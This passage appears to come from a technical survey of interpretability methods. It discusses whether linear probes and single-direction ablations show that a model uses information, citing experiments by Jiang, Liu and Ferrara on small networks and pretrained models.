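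Evidence that activations lack the information has to come from something other than the probe. For example, activations computed before someone flips a coin contain no information about the result, whatever any probe finds.

### Does the model use what the probe extracts?

A successful probe raises the separate question of whether the model uses the information. Researchers often test this by ablation. They remove the activation's component along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the direction and h the activation, the new activation is

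h′ = h − (h·w)w

Researchers usually take a large change in behaviour as evidence that the model needs the information, and a small change as evidence that it doesn't.

Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The models were small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which processes text through a running state. They had to solve three tasks:

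- Parity: say at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- Permutations: keep track of the order of three objects as they change places.
- Brackets: say how many brackets are currently open.

Each probe predicted the answer that its network had to give. Jiang trained four networks for each combination of task and design, 60 in all. In 58 of them, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy after one direction was ablated.

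In the main results, removing the direction reduced accuracy by about a third on brackets but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. An appendix gives larger losses for two of the parity models, 19% and 32%. Because the probed information was still there in all three tasks after the removal, the ablation supports neither of the usual conclusions, that the networks need this information for brackets and that they hardly need it for the other tasks.

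Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads only the first number. Ablation sets that number to zero, but a new probe can read the label from the second number just as accurately. The network's accuracy collapses if it also relied on the first number, but doesn't change if it relied on the second. In both cases, the network uses the label, and the activation still contains it after ablation.

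A stronger test is to remove one direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions this way and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and design lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy, but lost at most 4% when random directions were removed. So these networks did depend on the directions that had looked unimportant in the single ablation.

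On brackets, removing 100 random directions was itself very damaging, so Jiang compared the effects of removing 32 directions instead. The transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% when the 32 directions were random.

These networks were especially likely to depend on what the probe found, because they had to output the probed property, and for parity and permutations Jiang mostly removed it at the last layer. A language model doesn't have to output whether a message is a complaint, so it is less likely to depend on that information. The method also removes only what linear probes can extract, and often doesn't remove all of that within the limit of 100 directions. In one Mamba network trained on parity, the accuracy of linear probes fell to chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task, possibly by using a nonlinear code that the removals left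 intact.

The best layer for a probe may not be the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. In Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer that Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Probing and steering similarly have different optima.

Different directions can also classify about equally well, so accuracy doesn't identify a unique direction. In Liu's study of medical errors, the probes' weights had cosines of only 0.23 to 0.54 with the contrastive vectors, but the two methods had almost the same accuracy in classifying the errors (51.2% and 51.5%). At most one of these sets of directions can match those the model uses, and possibly neither does.

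A model may also fail to use information in its activations when the correct answer depends on it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the probe's accuracy on trials where the model chose the wrong candidate corresponds to about 2.3 nats of information about the right one. The model's own accuracy over all trials implies that its answers reflected at least 0.45 nats. The paper treats the 2.3-nat figure as a rough guide, because selecting only the errors changes how uncertain the answer was to begin with.

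Ferrara found a sharper contrast between two models' answers and probes on their activations. In more than 11,000 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers about whether anything had changed had an AUROC of 0.5007, close to chance, while probes on their later layers made no errors on the test examples. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, the model correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs involving directions it had not seen in training.

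The change still affected the original Qwen model's confidence. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. A claim that a model does or doesn't use some information should therefore specify the output, just as a claim about extractability should specify the classifier.
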